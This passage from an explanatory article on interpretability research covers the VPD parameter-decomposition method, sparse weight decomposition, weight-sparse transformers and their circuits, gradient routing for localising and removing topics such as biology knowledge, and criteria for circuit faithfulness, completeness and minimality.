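This second network is a transformer that reads the model's activations from all layers and positions. It includes later positions because a key at "princess", for example, matters only if a later token attends to it. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It only selects subcomponents and computes none of the output, so we can test its selections by running the model with them. But it doesn't explain why a subcomponent matters on one prompt and not on another.

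VPD then turns the importances into masks, which multiply the subcomponents:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, v_c^\top u_c + r_\Delta\, \Delta$$

Each $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if $g_c = 0.4$, it can take any value from 0.4 to 1.

VPD chooses the $r$ values in two ways. For random masks, it draws them uniformly and, at each position, applies the masks to a random selection of matrices. For adversarial masks, it uses gradient ascent to find values that change the output as much as possible. Restarting this search for every batch of texts would take too long, so during training VPD keeps the values from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per batch.

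Let $D_b(r)$ be the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models on text $b$, averaged over its tokens. There are $B$ texts of $T$ tokens each and $N$ weights to decompose. For each subcomponent, let $S_c = \sum_{b,t} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$ be its total importance over all positions, where $p$ is a positive exponent. The five losses are:

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
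| Random reconstruction | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b D_b(r)$ with random $r$ | Safe removal on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | $\max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D_b(r)$ | Safe removal in the worst case |
| Importance | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c S_c$ | Few important subcomponents per position |
| Frequency | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c S_c \log_2(1 + S_c)$ | Subcomponents that matter on few inputs |
| Remainder | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \Delta_{ij}^2$ | A small remainder |

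The sums over $c$ cover the subcomponents of all matrices. VPD minimises a weighted sum of the five losses. The importance loss pushes every $g_c$ towards 0, while the two reconstruction losses penalise removals that would change the output. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.1 still adds 0.40 to the importance loss, so this loss is close to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

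The frequency loss is meant to separate unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each at 2 of 8 positions, so that it has an importance of 1 at 4 positions. Splitting it in two wouldn't change the importance loss, because $4 = 2 + 2$, but it would reduce the frequency loss (before dividing by the number of positions) from $4 \log_2 5 \approx 9.3$ to $2 \times 2\log_2 3 \approx 6.3$. Braun and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used subcomponent has to be specified more precisely, which takes more bits. But they say they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

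### Why every combination matters

The two parts in the earlier example add 3 and −3 to a logit difference. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, they contribute $3m_1 - 3m_2$, so halving both is as harmless as removing both. If both had an importance of 0, VPD's masks would also include the harmful case in which only one stays, so training has to raise the importance of both to 1.

Random masks can miss this kind of damage if many parts each cause a little of it. For example, if there are 100 pairs of parts, and in each pair one part adds 0.03 to the logit difference and the other subtracts 0.03, random masks typically shift the logit difference by only about 0.12 because most of the errors cancel. An adversary that keeps all the positive parts and removes all the negative ones shifts it by 3.

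Testing every combination also rules out decompositions that have nothing to do with how the model works. Braun and colleagues imagine giving each training text $x$ its own part $\theta_x$. This part can be any set of parameter values that produces the right output on $x$ when the model runs with it alone, so we could choose it without looking inside the model. We then add one more part so that the parts sum to $\theta$. The model now needs only one part for each text, so removing all the others at once does no harm. But the decomposition is only a lookup table of the training texts and would fail on new ones.

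A model with a single weight of 6 shows how VPD's test detects this. Suppose we split the weight into a part of 6 for each of two texts and a third part of −6, so that the parts still sum to 6. On the first text, keeping only that text's part gives the correct weight. But keeping the second text's part as well gives a weight of 12, which doubles the output.

The same test discourages feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder improves its scores by replacing one general unit with several narrow ones. If VPD split a mechanism this way, the masks would partly switch on the narrow pieces that were supposed to be unimportant, which would make the output too large. Braun and colleagues checked this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times their usual number of subcomponents. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, whereas the number of units in use in transcoders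 grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence against splitting, although a stable count doesn't show that the subcomponents are the right ones.

A decomposition that passes the test would also let us combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second, keeping both sets should give the right output on both prompts. Researchers could then start with single prompts and work towards an account of a whole behaviour, such as choosing pronouns.

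### How well VPD reproduces the model

Braun and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices inside the layers of the 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each position, about 2.1% of those alive. The last layer accounted for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for only 19. The second layer's query matrix had just 15 live subcomponents, although its rank could be as high as 768.

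These are the losses on new text when the subcomponents replace the original matrices, leaving out the remainder:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
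| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each version with earlier stages of the original model's training. For example, 11.8% means that the original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute. Loss falls slowly late in training, so an increase of only about 0.01 lowers this measure to 82%. Braun and colleagues know of only one other published figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder in a single layer of GPT-4. VPD does well by comparison because it replaces every layer, but the two percentages are comparable only if both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

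If we want to explain each position with 205 subcomponents, the relevant loss is 2.94, which is 0.23 nats above the original. At that loss, the correct next token gets about 79% of its original probability, as a geometric mean. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on, so together those subcomponents still improve the predictions.

Adversarial masks do much more damage. Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of steps of gradient ascent:

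| Adversarial steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would differ from the original by at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than uniform guessing. The adversary had to use the same $r$ values on all 128 texts, so it couldn't succeed by exploiting a peculiarity of one text. So by VPD's definition, some combinations of low-importance subcomponents are not safe to remove. Braun and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, though they don't consider complete robustness a sensible goal.

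### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLPs at once. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or active parameters. They needed several counts because the units differ. VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder unit writes to several layers.

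But this comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to imitate each MLP's output. When Braun and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, so the results don't show that splitting parameters gives shorter explanations than splitting activations. VPD still did better than the transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective.

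The subcomponents also weren't clearly easier to interpret. Braun and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder units, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They scored better than units from transcoders trained on the model's final output.

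VPD's clearest practical advantage is that it applies to attention matrices in the same way as to MLPs.

### Attention spread over several heads

In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the preceding token, and VPD suggests that the same weights are responsible for this behaviour across the heads.

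Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention scores. For a given head, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c\, R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^\top\big)\,(x_j \cdot v_{c'})$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The vectors $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the parts that belong to this head. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model represents word order. With 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, the layer has 720 pairs to consider.

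The largest query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions, and the largest key subcomponent at 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. When Braun and colleagues removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference. The heads seem to copy different information from the preceding token, which might be why the model uses several of them, but the evidence for this is weak.

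Luger and colleagues suspected that some computations are spread over several heads, and this is a good candidate. However, VPD's losses favour such a result. One subcomponent covering all six heads adds 1 to the importance loss at each position where it matters, while six separate ones would add 6. If the heads attended to recent tokens independently but read the same input direction, VPD would still combine them. Removing the subcomponent also changes every head at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the heads share one mechanism or have several parallel ones.

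The same query subcomponent also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text when it is paired with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. A single subcomponent is therefore not always a separate mechanism, and here the pairs are easier to interpret.

Another pair is active more selectively. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make "is" attend to an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual". The query subcomponent responds just as strongly in "he is", but its importance there is usually low because no key matches it. The pair isn't very accurate, since it sometimes makes the verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. With VPD, researchers can trace such mistakes to particular directions in the weights.

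### Other ways to split the weights

Local loss landscape decomposition uses gradients instead of removals. It looks for low-rank directions in parameter space, chosen so that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient on any one input. These directions describe the effects of small changes to the weights, so they don't have to add up to the weights themselves.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a different definition of simplicity. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros. If $h$ is an input to the matrix, SWD looks for factors $A$ and $B$ that solve

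$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a rank-one unit, as in VPD, but it reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. SWD doesn't train a second network to choose units for each input. It can also use the weights alone, by minimising the squared difference between $W$ and $AB$.

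Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small. SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a version of VPD needed about a million. They then ranked the units by a gradient-based score on four tasks, including IOI, and replaced the activations of the lower-ranked ones with their averages. SWD needed fewer connections than the other methods to preserve the behaviour, and removing its highest-ranked units did more damage per connection. It had the same advantage on one matrix of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

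The experiments are also an outside test of VPD, which performed poorly. With its original objective, VPD improved slowly and levelled off at a higher loss than the other methods, so Yan and colleagues left it out of the circuit comparison. They used a modified version that learns to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's. This suggests that VPD can be hard to get working on a new model. But Yan and colleagues developed a competing method, and they tested VPD on single matrices, whereas Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once.

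Counting connections also favours SWD, because SWD's training limits the number of connections and VPD's doesn't. A VPD subcomponent in this matrix can connect to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The number of connections to the stream is a more doubtful measure of simplicity than the number of connections to neurons, because it depends on the stream's arbitrary axes.

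Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulated from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero entries. That is slightly better than the 3.45 reached by a model with equally sparse weights that was trained from the start on more than 100 times as much text. But after retraining, $AB$ is no longer chosen to match the original weights, so a circuit found in it may not be the one the original model uses.

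SWD also lacks VPD's requirement that, on any one input, most units be safe to remove in any combination. It takes little computation to produce convenient units for a circuit search, but its training does not require them to be separate mechanisms.

### Simplicity, interactions and scale

None of these methods has a general definition of a simple part. APD penalises rank and the number of layers, SPD fixes the rank at one, VPD adds a penalty on frequent use, and SWD limits the number of connections. These choices could lead to different splits of the same model. Braun and colleagues call their measures proxies and regard finding a principled measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

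Fixing the rank at one also moves the units away from the original aim of finding whole mechanisms. A mechanism such as the storage of a fact may span several layers, but a VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group the subcomponents afterwards. Braun and colleagues developed a method that groups subcomponents that are important at the same positions. This could miss an induction head, whose query works at the current token and whose key works at an earlier one. The team rarely used the groups in their analysis because the separate subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

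Grouping after training can also make the adversarial test stricter than it needs to be. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, the adversary can keep one and remove the other, although nobody studying the mechanism would separate them. Braun and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

An even larger gap concerns what happens between the matrices. A neuron's activation can't always be divided among its inputs, as with the two heads that could activate a ReLU neuron only together. You couldn't tell from the importances whether a neuron adds the signals from two subcomponents or detects that both are present, because both subcomponents could have an importance of 1 in either case.

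Preliminary tests by Braun and colleagues suggest that interactions between subcomponents at neurons are simpler than they could have been, but the team says the results are far from definitive. Yan and colleagues found a similar difficulty with their units in GPT-2. Units in the first matrix of an MLP, before the nonlinear function, interacted more widely than those in the second, which contributed almost independently.

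It is also unclear how well VPD will scale. Models with more than a trillion parameters are over 10,000 times as large as the one Braun and colleagues decomposed. Training VPD means running the whole model repeatedly with different masks, and searching for adversarial masks adds further passes. Braun and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text relevant to a particular question. This should take less computation, but it would miss any subcomponents the model uses only on other text.

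## Can training concentrate a behaviour in fewer weights?

Parameter decomposition looks for separate mechanisms in a model whose training did not encourage them. The alternative is to change the training so that the model's computations are easier to locate. Researchers have done this by keeping most of the weights at zero, and by choosing in advance which weights may learn from which data.

### Keeping most weights at zero

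Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every update they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number of entries they kept. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The optimizer still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

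A neuron with few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also makes the coordinates meaningful. We can rotate an ordinary model's residual stream, and its weights to match, without changing the output, but doing this to a sparse model would make its zero weights nonzero.

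The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one coordinate of the stream as a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search used a learned mask, as in subnetwork probing, but with each node either fully on or fully off. A switched-off node takes its average activation over the training text, at every position in every prompt. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, at which the right token gets a probability of about 86%.

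### A circuit with nine weights

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. The first MLP reads the embedding of the opening quotation mark. One of its neurons produces a positive signal for either kind of mark. Another produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key. Its query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
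3. The same head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number to the last position.
4. The sign of this number determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

This takes 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also checked that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value on all the training text raised the loss by 0.00003 nats, less than a fifth of the increase from setting it to zero.

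Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because one bracket adds 0.1 to an average over 10 tokens but only 0.01 to an average over 100. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. It also closed two brackets instead of one when a comment before a flat list contained unmatched brackets. These are good tests of the explanation because they were run on the whole model, not just the circuit.

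### Circuit size and cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one, with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they fixed a circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

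Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

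### Do the circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on children's stories. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, predicting question marks, this was true of only two of the three sparse models, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but Drori then compared them with the models they came from and found four problems:

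- **Nonsense tasks.** Pruning found a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes respond almost only to names.
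- **Changed roles.** One node detects questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Another responds to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori pruned with prompts in which the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found this wrong rule. They failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such prompts.

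Normalisation helps pruned circuits succeed. Suppose the final vector has length 10 and its component towards "she" is 1, so dividing by the length gives 0.1. If pruning reduces the length to 2 and the component to 0.6, the result rises to 0.3. When Drori fixed the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scales improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

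Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI researchers set them to their average values. Zeros gave smaller circuits in these models, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post found the evidence about changed roles very clear, but said zeros had generally given them larger circuits than averages. Another had seen similar problems when pruning graphs from parameter decomposition, and suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove, as VPD does.

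Drori faults the pruning method, not sparse training. The criticism matters more for the 16-fold figure, which is an average over all the tasks, than for the quotation-mark and bracket circuits, which the OpenAI researchers also checked by hand. They checked only three circuits this way. Some of the reduction might therefore come from sparse models being easier to prune into doing a task, even when they normally do it differently. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

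### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights, without any pruning, in four models: the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text. They had a language model write the rules described earlier for when a single weight matters. Each rule was a short piece of code that checked nearby tokens and applied to at most half of all positions. For each weight, the researchers took the best of about 100 candidate rules and tested it on text the language model hadn't seen.

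| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are of nonzero weights. The OpenAI model's rate is only about three times Pythia's on the original text, but nearly 40 times Pythia's on the strictest test. Many of the apparent explanations in the dense models therefore depended on the choice of text.

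Some of the explained weights show detail that a description of their neuron would miss. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs. Some of its weights activate it on words like "said" and "whispered", while others suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

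The rates depend on the method. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The comparison may also be biased against dense models. Most of their weights have such small effects that any rule is difficult to test, perhaps because each behaviour is spread across many more weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

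### Routing gradients to chosen weights

Sparse training leaves it to the model where to put each behaviour. With gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, researchers choose the place themselves. The method changes only the backward pass. If $a$ holds the activations of some neurons and $m$ is a mask chosen for the current token, the model uses

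$$\tilde a = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction doesn't change, but the backward signal is multiplied by $m$. If $m = 0$ for a neuron, its input weights learn nothing from that token. By using different masks for different data, researchers can direct what the model learns about a topic into a chosen set of weights.

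In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues allowed the model to learn to predict the token "California" only through the first coordinate of the residual stream in several middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with this coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen weights contain a useful feature, they reduce the errors on related text, so training is less likely to build the same feature into other weights. Routing may therefore have an advantage over filtering the training data, because it can also concentrate what the model learns from relevant text that nobody has labelled.

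Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then removed those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 nats on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on general text, so removal alone was not selective. They then trained the model briefly on general text and two of the biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text, which suggests that some of the knowledge was in the removed neurons.

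### More selective removal

Masking activations still lets a neuron's output weights learn, because their gradient depends on the neuron's activation and the backward signal after the neuron, and the neuron's own mask blocks neither. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) therefore masks the gradients of the weights themselves. In its method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), text labelled as belonging to the target topic updates only the chosen weights. On some of the other text, SGTM switches those weights off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may include unlabelled examples of the topic, trains the whole model normally.

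Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. When they set the reserved weights to zero, the model became worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without any articles labelled as biology. On general topics, the drop in performance was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

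Shilov and colleagues also measured how much further training a model needed to perform as well on biology as a normally trained model. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model that had unlearned biology after training, through a standard method, needed only 50. SGTM leaves the model slightly worse overall, which could slow relearning but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

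Absorption was strong in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the topic to remove. When the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are still tiny, and the researchers measured only prediction loss, not whether the models could answer questions about the topic.

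Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each topic a small extra MLP in every layer. The output of a layer's MLPs is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core MLP, which is always on, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether topic $i$ is allowed. Text on a topic always trains that topic's module but trains the core only some of the time. One model can then replace several models trained on different filtered datasets.

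Roland and colleagues tested a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories. They expressed each loss as the share of a normal model's training compute needed to reach it. A topic about aliens scored 0.99 with its module on. A topic whose module was off scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on that topic. Neither of these last two scores is near zero, presumably because the other stories teach most of the same language. The method's results also stayed close to those of data filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

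### Applying the results to ordinary models

A sparse transformer can close a string with nine weights, but a dense model may do it another way. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, and both kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly. This is some evidence that they work similarly, though different mechanisms could produce the same errors.

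Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models more directly with bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a small encoder and decoder before each attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models. The training loss penalises inaccurate translation. It also penalises any change from the dense model's output when text passes through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

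The researchers then took a prompt with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel to its value for a single mark, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a direction in the dense model's activations controls the choice of mark, but not that its weights calculate the choice in the same way as the sparse model's.

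Gradient routing reveals even less about ordinary models, since researchers know where the knowledge is only because they put it there. It also doesn't explain how the chosen weights use the knowledge, or how much they depend on the rest of the model. Applying it to a trained model doesn't automatically move existing knowledge into the chosen weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model and used gradient masking to direct learning about hazardous biology into them. After the researchers removed those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on questions about the subject, because masking had kept new learning out of the original experts without removing the knowledge already there.

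## How much of the model does one output need?

Nine weights are enough for a sparse transformer to close a string. The number is seldom this definite for ordinary models. Braun and colleagues studied how their 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They found a circuit of six parts using one test and a circuit of 150 parts using a stricter one. The model and prompt were the same, so the difference comes from what each test requires of a circuit.

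### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the set of all parts of a model. Let $S(K)$ be the score, such as a logit difference, when we keep only the parts in $K$ and replace the outputs of the others with reference values. $S(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty circuit, in which we replace every part's output.

A circuit $C$ is faithful if its score is close to the full model's. The reference values may produce part of the behaviour by themselves, so researchers often normalise the score:

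$$f(C) = \frac{S(C) - S(\varnothing)}{S(M) - S(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 2, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 1.7, then $f(C) = 1.2/1.5 = 80\%$, although 1.7 is 85% of 2. The normalised score becomes unstable when the empty circuit does almost as well as the full model. van Breda and Acar found this in their transformer that turns data points into formulas. When a formula needed an addition sign, the full model ranked it among its top two choices 94% of the time, and still did so 86% of the time with every component they were studying replaced. Because the gap is only 8 percentage points, a one-point change in the circuit's accuracy changes its normalised score by more than 12 points.

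A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who worked out the circuit for indirect object identification, require the circuit and the full model to respond alike when we remove the same parts from both:

$$\big|S(C \setminus K) - S(M \setminus K)\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

The 26-head circuit has 67 million subsets $K$, too many to test. Van Breda and Acar instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses, which takes far less computation.

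Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it could do without. The simple test removes each part from the circuit in turn and looks for a drop in the score. Wang and colleagues only ask that each part $c$ should matter once some other parts are gone:

$$\big|S(C \setminus K) - S(C \setminus (K \cup \{c\}))\big| > \epsilon \quad \text{for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{c\}$$

This lets a circuit include backups, which make no difference until something else fails.

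### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose a model outputs $\max(a, b)$, where part A supplies $a = 1$, part B supplies $b = 1$, and a removed part supplies 0. The full model outputs 1, and it still outputs 1 if we remove only one part. Each part is therefore sufficient on its own, and neither is necessary.

| Circuit | Faithful | Does removing it from the model destroy the behaviour? | Complete by Wang and colleagues' test | Minimal |
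|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by the looser test |

If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, there are two smallest circuits, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. If the output needed one part from each of ten such pairs, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest circuits, each with ten of the 20 parts.

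The strict test behind the 150-part circuit removes the supposedly unused parts in any combination, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If we call A important and B unused, the output stays at 1 however much of B we remove, so A passes the test alone, and B does too for the same reason. A circuit that passes must include parts that cancel each other out, but it can still leave out a backup.

The experiments on self-repair showed that trained models contain backups. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. The networks were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could be interpreted as more than one algorithm. Nobody can list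 all the candidates in a language model, so someone who publishes one circuit usually can't tell how many others would have passed the same tests.

### Why the size depends on the method

Many searches only penalise circuits for doing worse than the model. van Breda and Acar look for the circuit that minimises

$$|C| + 100 \sum_i \max\big(0,\; T_i - S_i(C)\big)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components, $S_i(C)$ is the circuit's performance on measure $i$, and $T_i$ is the required level. Exceeding that level costs nothing. On formulas that needed a logarithm, the full model ranked the logarithm first 31% of the time, and their 50-component circuit did so 66% of the time. It is hard to see how this circuit could be an accurate description of a model that usually gets the question wrong.

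The answer also depends on how a circuit is scored. Van Breda and Acar found a 47-component circuit by judging logits, with average activations as reference values. It kept about three-quarters of the full model's normalised logit score for the logarithm but never ranked the logarithm first. Their logit criterion also averages the signed shortfall over prompts, so a circuit can pass by scoring too high on some prompts and too low on others.

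Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reported similar problems in language models in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They measured the faithfulness of known circuits while varying how they ablated the rest of the model, and found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly unimportant details. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Part of the reason is that the reference values help define the task, as in the earlier example of replacing one name with another.

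### Six subcomponents or 150

Braun and colleagues used VPD to split the model's weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents. VPD marks an average of 205 subcomponents as important at each position, or about 600 for a three-token prompt, but these have to reproduce the model's predictions at all three positions. To explain only the prediction of "her" after "lost", Braun and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for this one prompt, looking for the fewest subcomponents that would keep the probability of "her" high.

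They did this in two ways. Plain pruning multiplies each subcomponent by its importance, so that the unimportant ones disappear together. Adversarial pruning also applies the random and adversarial masks from VPD's training. These are the probabilities of the correct pronoun:

| Prompt | Subcomponents kept | Full model | Circuit alone | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
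| "The princess lost", plain pruning | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "The princess lost", adversarial pruning | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "The prince lost", adversarial pruning | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. In the first, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", one in the last layer's value matrix reads the result, and one in the last layer's output matrix writes it at "lost". In the second, two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and promote a pronoun.

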